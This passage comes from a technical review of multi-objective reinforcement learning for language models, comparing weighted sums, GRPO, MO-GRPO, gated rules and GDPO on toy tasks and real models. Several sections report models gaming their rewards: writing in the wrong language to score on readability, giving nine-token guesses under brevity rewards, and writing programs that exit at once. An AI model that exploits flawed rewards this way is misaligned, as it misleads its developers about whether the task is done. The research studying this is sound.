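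This argument assumes that a policy can make one random choice and keep to it for the whole episode. Reinforcement learning more often uses stationary policies, which choose at random in each state and have no memory. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality*, proved that the set is convex for these too, in tasks with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards. They say the opposite belief had stood for more than a decade, but it was not universal. Hayes and colleagues cite a 2009 result that mixtures of the policies a weighted sum finds are enough to build the whole front.

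Lu, Herman and Yu give two reasons why weighted sums do so badly in experiments. First, most algorithms favour policies that do not randomise, although almost all the points on a typical front require randomisation. Second, the right weights are almost impossible to hit. In Deep Sea Treasure, a weight of 0.128 on treasure makes every mixture of the two end routes equally good, so an algorithm could return any of them. With any other weight, it returns one of the ends.

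Their remedy is to add a strongly concave term to the reward, such as the entropy of the policy, which is higher when the policy's choices are more evenly spread. This bends the flat parts of the front slightly outwards. Each set of weights then has exactly one best outcome, and a small change in the weights changes the outcome only a little. On four simulated robots, the resulting algorithm outperformed earlier methods based on weighted sums, and its results varied much less between random seeds than those of the closest competitor. A stronger entropy term made training more stable, but final performance dropped at the strongest setting they tried on one robot.

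Language model training usually includes such a term already. An entropy bonus is the same thing as a KL penalty towards a policy that chooses uniformly at random, and the usual alignment objective has a KL penalty towards the base policy. To see the effect, suppose a submarine's base policy heads for the nearest or the deepest treasure with equal probability, and set β at 5:

| Weight on treasure | Chance of going deep, no penalty | Chance of going deep, β = 5 |
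| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0% | 31% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 65% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 88% |

With the penalty, a weight of about 0.16 gives the 72% mixture. A fixed KL budget also preserves the convexity, because a mixture of two policies never diverges from the base policy by more than the weighted average of their divergences.

### What happens in language models

A language model gives a probability to every response, so it can mix responses just as the submarine mixes routes. A mixture of two probability distributions over responses is another such distribution, so the set of possible average rewards is convex. *Panacea* (2024), which trains a single model over the whole range of weightings, uses this fact to prove that weighted sums can recover the entire front. The proof assumes that the model can represent the distributions it needs.

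*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that fixed weights provably miss the non-convex parts of a front, and that this is especially serious for language models because the map from their parameters to their objectives is highly non-linear and non-convex. It proposes adjusting the weights during training. Across several datasets and model families, this consistently produced solutions that dominated those from fixed weights, in fewer training steps.

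This is a useful result, but a concave front does not explain it. If one policy dominates another, it also has a higher weighted sum for any positive weights. The runs with fixed weights therefore failed to maximise their own objective, unless the better policies had moved further from the base policy. In Deep Sea Treasure, by contrast, optimising the weighted sum does reach its maximum, and no fixed route dominates the two that it returns. A non-linear map from parameters to outcomes also does not by itself make the set of outcomes non-convex. For example, a model with one adjustable number for every response turns those numbers into probabilities non-linearly, but it can still approximate any distribution arbitrarily closely.

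The non-linear map can also leave training stuck at a poor solution, which may have happened with the fixed weights, and it can prevent the model from producing some mixtures.

Limits on a model can make the toy lesson apply again. Suppose a model answers in two sentences, each either compliant or cautious. Two compliant sentences score 1 for helpfulness, two cautious ones score 1 for harmlessness, and one of each makes no sense and scores 0 on both. A model that can coordinate its sentences could comply fully half the time and be fully cautious half the time, averaging 0.5 on each objective. If it must instead choose each sentence independently, with probability p of complying, it averages p² for helpfulness and (1 − p)² for harmlessness. At p = 0.5 that is 0.25 on each, because half its answers make no sense. The front curves inward, as it does in Deep Sea Treasure, so any weighted sum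 is highest at p = 0 or p = 1.

Real language models generate their second sentence with the first as input, so this limit does not apply to them. Other limits might, especially when developers train only a small part of the network. How often they do in practice has to be measured, because it does not follow from the theorems.

There is also a cheap way around the problem. A developer with two finished models can send each request to one of them at random, which achieves every average between the two, whatever the limits of either model. (Averaging the two models' parameters is a different operation and does not guarantee this.)

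A language model that always gives its most likely response can still come close to mixing two behaviors. If it refuses 500 of 1,000 similar prompts and complies with the other 500, its average scores will be about the same as those of a model that flips a coin on each prompt to decide whether to refuse. The set of achievable average scores over many prompts is therefore nearly convex, even when no single response is random.

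### Average scores and single responses

The convexity argument applies to average scores, but people often care more about each response. For example, a model that refuses half the time might have the same average caution score as a moderately cautious model, but its individual responses would not be moderately cautious.

Researchers distinguish two criteria. Let R be the list of rewards from one run of a policy, and let u be a utility function, which turns such a list into a single number for how good it is. One can average the rewards and then apply the utility function, or apply it to each run and then average:

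$$\underbrace{u\big(\mathbb{E}[R]\big)}_{\text{utility of the expected return}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[u(R)\big]}_{\text{expected utility of the return}}$$

Researchers call these scalarised expected returns and expected scalarised returns. They are equal if u is a weighted sum, but otherwise they can favour very different policies. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter. The first criterion fits if the employer is flexible, because arriving early on some days makes up for arriving late on others. The commuter needs the second if the employer fines every late arrival.

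Suppose the submarine's crew needs a treasure worth at least 50 within 14 steps, and any other outcome is worthless to them. The 72% mixture meets this target on average, so it succeeds under the first criterion. But each trip either takes 19 steps or brings back a treasure worth 1, so the crew never gets what it needs and the expected utility is zero. The fixed route to the treasure worth 50 meets the target every time. Judged by expected utility, the fixed routes that the weighted sum skipped are therefore worth having.

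The same thing can happen with the request about a locked car. Suppose the careful answer now scores only 0.45 on both objectives, a refusal still scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and full instructions score the reverse. Let the utility of a response be the lower of its two scores.

| Policy | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness | Utility of the averages | Average utility |
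| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the careful answer | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Refusal half the time, full instructions half the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

No weighting of the two scores selects the careful answer, because its weighted sum is always 0.45 and one of the other answers always gets at least 0.5. A developer who wants the careful answer has to use something other than a weighted sum.

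The right criterion probably depends on the objective. A company that pays for every word its model produces may care only about average length. But an unnecessary refusal to one user doesn't make up for dangerous instructions given to another, so it seems harmlessness should be judged for each response.

The second criterion is hard to optimise in many toy tasks because the utility function applies to the total reward from a whole episode. Standard algorithms rely on splitting that total into the reward so far and the reward to come, and Hayes and colleagues explain that a non-linear utility function does not allow this. The problem does not arise when a language model receives its scores once, at the end of a response. The developer can then apply u to each response's scores and train on the result as an ordinary single reward.

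Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*. They object that a plain sum does not distinguish between a response with one terrible score and a response that is slightly mediocre on everything. They transformed the harmlessness score h before adding it to the helpfulness score, an approach borrowed from the economics of consumption. In their preferred version, a negative h counts double, and a positive h becomes ln(1 + h), so further gains matter less and less.

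Suppose one response scores 3 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 on both. The plain sums are both 1. After the transformation, the first response scores −1 and the second 0.91.

The researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, with and without the transformation, and had another language model compare the answers. Leaving out ties, the version trained with the transformation won 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. Because 55% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, the difference was smaller than the 75% win rate makes it seem.

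Both parts of the transformation seemed to matter, but the extra penalty for negative scores seemed to matter more. Without it, the model often dodged questions and won only 7% of helpfulness comparisons. Without the logarithm, the model won 65% of comparisons on harmlessness and 60% on helpfulness, which is arguably as good as the result with the full transformation.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The baseline was a single weighted sum with equal weights, so some of the improvement might have come simply from making harmlessness count for more. The results also varied widely. When the researchers transformed the helpfulness score instead, one version's win rate on harmlessness went from 72% to 52% and then to 86% as they raised the threshold from −5 to −3 and then to 0. That looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of the threshold.

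*Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends Pareto optimality from average returns to whole distributions of returns, instead of relying on a utility function chosen in advance. Self-driving cars are one motivation. Under this comparison, a policy that is always careful differs from one that alternates between extremes, even if their average returns match.

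### More objectives

Deep Sea Treasure has two objectives, and much of what makes it easy disappears as the number grows. One way to explore a front is to try every set of weights in steps of 0.1. With two objectives there are 11 such sets. With k objectives there are

$$\binom{k+9}{k-1}$$

which is 66 for three objectives and 1,001 for five. For the 19 objectives that one language model system handles, it is about 13 million. Nobody is going to train a language model 1,001 times.

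Reymond and colleagues saw this growth in Walkroom, a toy task they built with an adjustable number of objectives. The agent walks through a grid with one dimension per objective, and each step subtracts 1 from the return on that dimension's objective. They tested two to nine objectives. The Radial Algorithm, which needs a separate policy for each weighting, did worst on every measure and took too much computation to run beyond five objectives. Their own method, which uses a single network, ran with up to nine. The evolutionary method matched or beat the single network on the worst-case measure with up to four objectives but fell behind with more, so a ranking of methods from two-objective tasks may not hold for five.

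The front itself also grows. Take 1,000 random points with independent scores on two objectives, and sort them from best to worst on the first. A point is undominated only if its second score is the highest so far. For the i-th point in the list, the chance of this is 1/i, so the expected number of undominated points is

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{1000} \approx 7.5$$

With three objectives, the i-th point is undominated if it is on the two-objective front of the first i points for the other two scores. That front has 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i points on average, and dividing by i gives the chance that the i-th point is one of them. Adding up these chances gives about 29. Repeating the argument gives the figures for more objectives:

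| Objectives | Sets of weights in steps of 0.1 | Undominated points among 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 11 | 7 |
| 3 | 66 | 29 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 157 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 765 |

Keeping only undominated policies rules out more than 99% of random alternatives when there are two objectives, but less than a quarter when there are ten. With ten objectives, the developer therefore still needs some other way to choose among the many policies that remain.

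These figures assume that the objectives are unrelated, and correlation can change them greatly. If two objectives rank the points in the same order, only one point is undominated, but if they rank them in opposite orders, all 1,000 are.

Partial correlation has a partial effect. One simple measure of the effective number of objectives divides k² by the sum of the squares of all the entries in the correlation matrix:

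$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k^2}{\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}^2}$$

This measure equals k when the k objectives are unrelated and 1 when they are all perfectly correlated. It is 1.9 for three objectives where helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94 and harmlessness is unrelated to either. It is also 1.9 for nineteen scores with a correlation of 0.7 between every pair. In either case, a developer could reasonably combine the correlated scores and explore two or three directions instead of a full grid.

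Because this measure squares the correlations, however, it ignores their sign. Two objectives with a correlation of −0.94 also count as roughly one, but they conflict almost completely along the one direction that remains. In the earlier example with normal rewards, steps of 0.1 were much finer than necessary at a correlation of 0.8 but too coarse at −0.8.

Developers also have to estimate the correlations from reward models, whose shared errors can make conflicting objectives appear to agree. If developers then combined the two scores, they would lose the only separate measurement of the objective that was getting worse.

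## Training rules tested on bandits and then on language models

Developers who train on several rewards need a rule for turning each response's scores into a training signal. Many add the scores together and then apply GRPO. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in this practice, and their correction worked on both a toy task and language models. A year later, another team built a different toy task in which the same correction can fail, and found that it also failed on some language models.

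### How GRPO combines rewards

GRPO gives each response an advantage, which is its reward minus the average for the group sampled for the same prompt, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. With K rewards, the usual advantage of response g is

$$A_g = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} R_i(g) - \text{mean}\big(\sum_i R_i\big)}{\text{std}\big(\sum_i R_i\big)}$$

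The division puts different prompts on the same scale, but it does nothing to put different rewards on the same scale. If one reward varies much more between responses than the others, it accounts for most of the variation in the sum. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how much this matters. For large groups and uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

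$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2}}$$

where σ is a reward's standard deviation. With two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so training almost ignores the first.

MO-GRPO, their correction, normalises each reward separately and then adds the results:

$$A_g^{\text{MO}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{R_i(g) - \text{mean}(R_i)}{\text{std}(R_i)}$$

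Both correlations are then 0.71. Changing a reward's units, for example by marking out of 100 instead of 1, no longer makes a difference.

An invented example with four translations of one sentence shows the effect. Readability varies more than accuracy, as it did in their experiments.

| Translation | Accuracy | Readability | GRPO advantage | MO-GRPO advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | −1.02 | 0.03 |
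| B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.62 | 0.60 | −0.86 | −1.23 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.43 | 0.31 |

GRPO gives the most credit to D, the least accurate translation. MO-GRPO gives the most to B, which is good on both counts.

### A bandit without a trade-off

Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO on a bandit, a task in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms and each arm pays a random reward. Theirs had 50 arms. Each arm k had a value μₖ, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and each choice produced three rewards:

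- The first was μₖ plus noise with a standard deviation of 10.
- The second was μₖ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, minus a tenth of the first reward.
- The third was μₖ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

The agent was a small neural network that sampled eight arms at a time for 5,000 steps. Over five random seeds, MO-GRPO found a better policy faster than GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues report that GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all.

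The bandit experiment uses a second reward that is negatively correlated with the first to make the task harder, but this correlation is only in the noise. The mean rewards for arm k are μₖ, 0.9μₖ and μₖ, so the arm with the highest μₖ is best on all three and the Pareto front is a single point. Any positive weights select the same arm. The expected first and third rewards are also equal for every policy, so GRPO cannot have learned one without the other and was just slow to find the best arm.

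The task therefore tests how well each rule works with noisy rewards. Suppose two arms differ in value by 1. Their summed rewards differ by 2.9 on average, but the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 9.1, so the ratio of difference to noise is 0.32. Under separate normalisation, with large groups and all arms equally likely, the ratio is 2.3. Distinguishing the arms equally well with GRPO would take about 50 times as many samples.

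An agent that ignored the first two rewards would do even better, because the difference would then be ten times the noise. Ignoring two of three objectives would be a very bad strategy in a task with a real trade-off.

### Translation

The language model experiments did have a trade-off. Ichihara and colleagues trained three small models to translate English into readable Japanese. The rewards were BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a human one, and an automatic readability score. Before this training, the readability scores of the models' translations varied two to four times as much as their BLEURT scores, depending on the model and the kind of text. GPT-4o-mini then judged each trained model's translations against those of its base model.

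| Model | BLEURT: base, GRPO, MO-GRPO | Readability: base, GRPO, MO-GRPO | Preferred to base: GRPO, MO-GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 0.65, 0.60, 0.66 | 0.67, 0.90, 0.69 | 35.6%, 68.8% |
| Sarashina | 0.66, 0.62, 0.69 | 0.70, 0.86, 0.76 | 66.0%, 76.8% |
| Qwen | 0.67, 0.65, 0.67 | 0.66, 0.74, 0.67 | 53.0%, 88.8% |

GRPO optimized for readability over accuracy, as expected from the formula. The Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing in Japanese. One of its English answers scored 0.99 for readability. MO-GRPO avoided this and won more comparisons than GRPO for every model.

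The Qwen result is odd because MO-GRPO barely changed either reward, yet the judge preferred its translations nearly nine times out of ten. Either training improved something that neither reward measured, or the judge was biased.

The readability score was also faulty, because it gave high marks to text in the wrong language. When Llama translated into Chinese, GRPO raised the share of answers in a language other than Chinese from 14.7% to 68.7%, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%. Ichihara and colleagues then added a large penalty for answers that were not in Chinese. With the penalty, the judge preferred GRPO's translations to the base model's in 71.5% of comparisons, up from 33.2%, and MO-GRPO's in 74.0%, up from 71.7%. Most of MO-GRPO's advantage over GRPO had therefore come from not exploiting the faulty score.

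Another check suggests that the exact form of MO-GRPO matters less than getting the reward scales roughly right. The researchers estimated each reward's mean and variance once, on older data, and normalised with those fixed values throughout training, which is in effect a weighted sum with sensible weights. This did almost as well as MO-GRPO and also avoided the failure. They still prefer to normalise within each group because the means and variances differ between kinds of text.

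Ichihara and colleagues also tested two rewards that conflict more directly, in general instruction following. One was a reward model that tends to favour long answers, and the other rewarded answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. The researchers call this the best behaviour when both rewards matter. That is reasonable if the rewards matter equally, but the method produced almost no improvement. The researchers acknowledge that equal weighting can cause problems when one objective has priority or one reward model is more reliable than another.

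### A toy task with a shortcut

Li and colleagues studied the case where one objective does have priority. Their toy task has a primary reward, such as a correct answer, and an auxiliary reward, such as a short one. Each reward is either 0 or 1. The policy chooses between three actions. One earns nothing. The other two depend on two numbers:

- Compatibility, written η, is the chance that a response earns both rewards.
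- The primary success rate, ρ, is the chance that a response aimed at the primary reward earns it when it does not earn both.

The auxiliary action always earns the auxiliary reward and also earns the primary reward with probability η. The primary action earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise, it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ, or nothing.

Suppose the compatibility is 0.1 and the success rate is 0.9. The auxiliary action's average summed reward is 1 + 0.1 = 1.10. The primary action earns the primary reward with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 and the auxiliary reward with probability 0.1, so its average sum is 1.01. The auxiliary action has the higher sum even though the primary action rarely fails. If the true reward gives the primary reward a weight of 0.9 and the auxiliary reward a weight of 0.1, the primary action is better, with an average of 0.83 compared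 with 0.19.

Li and colleagues proved that, for any compatibility and success rate below 1, GRPO's average update eventually moves all the probability to the auxiliary action, wherever the policy starts. Their theorem covers every symmetric rule, meaning one that gives the same score if the two rewards swap places, as long as earning a reward never lowers the score and earning one scores higher than earning none.

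This follows from comparing the two actions under the same random draw. If one action earns both rewards, so does the other, and they tie. Otherwise the auxiliary action always earns one reward, while the primary action earns one only if it succeeds. A symmetric rule values the two single rewards equally, so the auxiliary action never scores lower and sometimes scores higher.

Maximizing the plain sum leads to the auxiliary action, which would be the right choice if developers valued the two rewards equally. But they usually add a brevity reward as a minor preference, and the sum gives it the same weight as correctness.

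### Why separate normalisation can make it worse

The theorem does not cover MO-GRPO, because MO-GRPO doesn't combine the rewards into a single total before normalising. But Li and colleagues calculated its average updates numerically, and in the example above it also ends up choosing the auxiliary action, after about 7,200 updates compared with 10,200 for GRPO.

For example, in a hypothetical group of eight answers to one mathematics problem, six are long and correct, one is long and wrong, and one is short and wrong.

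| Answer | GRPO on the sum | MO-GRPO | Auxiliary reward only if correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long and correct (six) | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Short and wrong | 0.38 | 0.91 | −1.73 |
| Long and wrong | −2.65 | −2.11 | −1.73 |

GRPO gives the short, wrong answer as much credit as a correct one. MO-GRPO gives it more than four times as much, because only one answer in the group was short and dividing each reward by its standard deviation magnifies rare successes. The same correction that protects a low-variance reward in translation therefore amplifies a rare shortcut here.

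This amplification weakens when the rewards are more compatible. With a success rate of 0.9 and groups of eight, MO-GRPO always abandons the primary action if compatibility is below 0.18. Above that threshold, the result depends on the starting policy. At a success rate of 0.8, the threshold rises to 0.49, so harder tasks need much more compatible rewards to avoid this outcome.

Putting a smaller weight on the auxiliary reward does not solve the problem on hard prompts, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose none of the eight answers is correct and two are short. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, the short answers score 0.1 and the others 0. After normalisation the short answers have an advantage of 1.73, as they would with a weight of 0.001. Without the division, a smaller weight would work in the toy task, because the primary action would win whenever the auxiliary weight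 was less than ρ times the primary weight.

Li and colleagues instead propose a gated rule, which counts the auxiliary reward only if the response earns the primary one. In its standard form, a wrong answer scores 0, a correct long answer 0.5 and a correct short answer 1. They prove that GRPO with this rule always ends up choosing the primary action, as long as that action can succeed and the compatibility is below 1.

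### The rules on mathematics and code

The researchers then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. The primary reward was for a correct final answer. The auxiliary reward was for any response under 200 tokens in one test and for any negative final answer in the other, although only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. The table gives pass@4, the share of problems with at least one correct answer out of four.

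| Training | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answer, 1.7B | Negative answer, 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Plain sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Sum weighted 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Gated rule | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

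With the brevity reward, MO-GRPO reduced the 4B model's answers to an average of nine tokens, just enough to state a guess. Training on correctness alone gave answers averaging 310 tokens. The gated rule shortened answers to 175 tokens but lowered pass@4 by about five points.

The one exception among the rules that collapsed was the weighted sum, which held up at 4B with the negative-answer reward but failed at 1.7B. A developer who tuned the weights on the larger model would have had no warning about the smaller one. It is not clear why the two models differed, and the larger one might also have collapsed with longer training. A 30B model trained on the plain sum with the same auxiliary reward kept pace with correctness-only training for most of the run, then fell to 4% accuracy.

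Rewarding only answers that were both correct and short also failed, with a pass@4 of 0.219 at 4B. That rule gives no reward for a long correct answer, but a short guess is occasionally right and gets rewarded. The gated rule avoids this by giving a long correct answer half credit. Moskovitz and colleagues' constrained method also collapsed, though the version tested was an adaptation with a single, arbitrary target.

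The pattern was similar on programming tasks. The auxiliary reward went to programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did. Under MO-GRPO, the 4B model learned to write programs that exited immediately, and its pass@4 fell from 0.459 before training to 0.123. Under the gated rule, it reached 0.585. On two Llama models, the negative-answer reward again ruined performance in mathematics under every rule except the gated one.

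The gated rule did less well with the brevity objective on Llama. Training for correctness alone gave an accuracy of 0.766 on both Llama models, while the gated rule gave 0.657 on one and 0.627 on the other. The constrained method, which had collapsed on Qwen, kept accuracy above 0.6 on both.

### How far to trust the comparison

These experiments show that MO-GRPO can fail badly, but they give little evidence of how often it would fail in ordinary use. Li and colleagues designed the auxiliary rewards themselves. Nobody would deliberately reward negative answers, and the researchers chose the 3-millisecond limit because no correct program could meet it. The brevity reward is more realistic, but the test conditions made correct answers hard to produce. Responses were limited to 512 tokens and the untrained 4B model's averaged 497, so many were probably cut off before reaching an answer. Only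 about 5% were correct. At that rate, about two thirds of groups of eight would contain no correct answer, and brevity would be the only signal in those groups.

Adding a brevity reward reduced accuracy much less with a 30B model and a limit of 4,096 tokens. Training on the plain sum of the correctness and brevity rewards gave a final accuracy of 0.579, compared with 0.708 for training on correctness alone.

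The researchers were also comparing their own method with a rival, MO-GRPO, which they had implemented themselves. They trained MO-GRPO without a KL penalty, whereas Ichihara and colleagues had used one with a coefficient of 0.04. A penalty might have kept the model from giving nine-token answers. But when Li and colleagues added one to the plain sum, a coefficient of 0.01 did not prevent the collapse, and with a coefficient of 1 the model learned little. They did not try values in between.

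The gated rule also needs a primary reward. That suits mathematics, where a short wrong answer is worthless, but it suits helpfulness and harmlessness less well. If helpfulness were the gate, a safe refusal to a dangerous request would get no credit for being safe. Li and colleagues leave multiple primary rewards to future work.

### The evidence in favour

Other teams have found that normalising rewards separately helps. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) make the most thorough case in *GDPO*. Their method normalises each reward separately, as MO-GRPO does, then rescales the advantages across the whole training batch so that they don't grow as developers add rewards. Because each group's advantages already average zero, the rescaling multiplies them all by the same factor and cannot change which response in a group gets more credit. GDPO should therefore be open to the same shortcut as MO-GRPO,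 although Li and colleagues did not test it.

Liu and colleagues start from a different flaw in GRPO. Suppose two responses are scored on two rewards, each 0 or 1, and the first response earns neither. GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second response earns one reward or both. If it earns both, GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 before the rescaling, so a response that does well on both rewards is reinforced more strongly.

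In Liu and colleagues' other example, two responses earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. With equal weights GDPO does too, contrary to their claim, because each response's two normalised scores are equal in size and opposite in sign, so they cancel.

The experiments are more persuasive than this argument. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5B Qwen model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the right format. GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting over five runs, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation never learned the format. On programming problems with two rewards, GDPO passed more tests than GRPO on all four benchmarks.

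Their mathematics experiment is the closest to those of Li and colleagues, because it combined correctness with a limit on length. The limit was 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the results for a 1.5B model were:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29.8% | 91.5% |
| GRPO | 23.1% | 10.8% |
| GDPO | 29.4% | 6.5% |

GDPO kept nearly all the accuracy that GRPO lost. But under both rules, the model reached almost a full length score within about 100 steps, and correctness fell meanwhile. The model learned the easier reward first, as in the toy task of Li and colleagues, but this time correctness recovered. Reducing the weight on length did not reliably change which reward the model prioritized. On a 7B model, reducing it from 1 to 0.5 had little effect, and the model clearly exceeded the length limit more often only at 0.25.

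Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only to correct answers. A wrong answer scores 0, a correct long one 1 and a correct short one 2. These scores are double the gated rule's, and GRPO's normalisation removes the factor of two, so the two rules are identical under GRPO. The 7B model's accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO. Gating and separate normalisation therefore seem to solve different problems, and using both gave the best result.

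Results from two other teams support normalising each reward separately, though their rewards were quite different. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRLa*, trained a model to describe images, rewarding it for precision, coverage and language quality. On a benchmark of correct and complete descriptions, their full method scored 52.0. When they added the rewards together before normalising, the score was 38.0, below the untrained model's 43.3.

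In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained a model without correct answers, rewarding it for agreeing with its own other answers and for being confident. When they added the two rewards together before normalising, confidence dominated the update by roughly a factor of ten. Normalising each reward separately kept training stable for longer than using either reward alone, but accuracy on school mathematics still fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260. To prevent this, they had to add a penalty on the small share of tokens that most reduced the variety of the model's output. Each result comes from a single run, but the collapse suggests that putting two unreliable rewards on the same scale does not make them reliable.

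### Why only one toy task predicted the collapse

In the 50-arm bandit, no arm earns more of one reward by giving up another. A training rule can learn slowly there, but it cannot settle on the wrong objective, so the bandit could not have revealed the failure that Li and colleagues found. Their own toy task includes an action that reliably earns the easy reward and usually misses the hard one. For the Qwen models, the nine-token guess was the equivalent action.

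The prediction from the bandit experiment held in translation, but partly for a different reason. In the bandit, the high-variance reward varied because of noise, which slowed learning on all objectives. In translation, readability scores varied because of real differences between responses, and GRPO learned very efficiently to produce the higher-scoring ones. Separate normalisation helped in both cases. Accuracy in translation also gave a usable signal on every prompt, since even a poor translation gets some BLEURT score, whereas a correctness reward gives no signal when every answer in the group is wrong.

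The theorem is also a poor guide to any particular training run. It implies that a symmetric rule ends with the auxiliary action whenever the compatibility and the success rate are both below 1, but getting there can take a very long time. With a compatibility of 0.8 and a success rate of 0.5, Li and colleagues needed a million updates from one starting point. That may be why the models Liu and colleagues trained did not collapse in 500 steps. Their 1.5B model started with 84% of its answers correct and 65% within the length limit on MATH, which is an easier benchmark than AIME. The two rewards were therefore far more compatible than with a 200-token limit and a model that was right 5% of the time.

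Developers who estimate the two numbers by sampling from the base policy might miss the shortcut. Before training, only about 1% of the Qwen 4B model's answers were under 200 tokens and 0.5% were negative. A short training run on each reward alone is more revealing, and Li and colleagues use such runs to choose which reward should be the gate. After 300 steps, they measure how far each run has moved the model from the base policy, using the KL divergence per token. In the mathematics and programming tests on Qwen, the auxiliary reward had moved the model between 2.8 and 23 times as far as correctness had. Developers can use a large movement to decide where to start reading the model's answers, though it does not prove that the reward is bad.

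## Objectives that share one network's parameters

The toy tasks used to compare training rules have a single state, so a rule can only go wrong in how it ranks a few actions. In a language model, an update meant for one prompt also changes the answers to others, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Shared parameters can therefore create a trade-off even when the rewards allow a model to do well on both objectives.

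### How one update changes many answers

In Deep Sea Treasure's table, each entry can change alone. For contrast, take an invented model with only two parameters, θ, which either complies with a request or refuses. It describes each prompt by two numbers, x, and its log-odds of complying are θ·x. If a gradient step raises the log-odds on prompt x by 1, it changes the log-odds on another prompt x′ by

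$$\frac{x\cdot x'}{x\cdot x}$$

In a table, x·x′ is 0 for any two different prompts. Suppose instead that a question about medicine doses and a request for help with a poisoning both have descriptions of length 1, and that x·x′ is 0.6 because the prompts are so similar. Training that raises compliance with the question from 50% to 88% adds 2 to its log-odds. It also adds 1.2 to the log-odds for the poisoning request, which raises compliance with that request from 10% to 27%.

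Training on both prompts would undo the damage. The two descriptions differ, so some setting of the two parameters makes the model answer the question and refuse the request. If the model had only one parameter, which set a single compliance rate for all prompts, no such setting would exist. A model that answered 70% of the medical questions would refuse only 30% of the poisoning requests, however the developers weighted the rewards.

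Sharing parameters also has advantages. *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (Crawshaw, 2020) lists better data efficiency and less overfitting among them. Without sharing, a model would have to learn to refuse each harmful request separately.

### Interference in reward models

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova looked for this interference inside reward models. They trained six small networks on the helpfulness pairs in HH-RLHF, the harmlessness pairs, or both, using three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 54 reward models. The table shows average accuracy (%) on held-out pairs of the same kind or kinds used in training.

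| Network | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 69.2 | 70.3 | 64.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3 | 72.0 | 68.2 |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1 | 72.1 | 64.7 |
| SmolLM2 135M | 70.3 | 70.6 | 64.4 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 72.8 | 72.3 | 68.5 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 74.5 | 73.8 | 73.2 |

Every mixed model did worse than both of its specialists. In the SmolLM2 family, the gap between the mixed model and the average specialist shrank from 6.0 points to 4.0 and then 1.0 as the network grew. In the GPT-2 family it did not shrink, although the results for the largest mixed model varied a lot between seeds.

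The gap may come from the mixed model's harder task rather than from interference. On HH-RLHF, a specialist can rely on one rule, either favouring compliance or favouring refusal, but a mixed model also has to identify which kind of prompt it has been given. Larger networks may be better at identifying the prompt type.

Results on XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with safe ones that only sound dangerous, support this reading. These are average accuracies (%) across the six networks:

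| Better answer in the pair | Harmlessness model | Helpfulness model | Mixed model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing | 98.7 | 11.5 | 86.1 |
| Helping | 5.8 | 91.4 | 63.9 |

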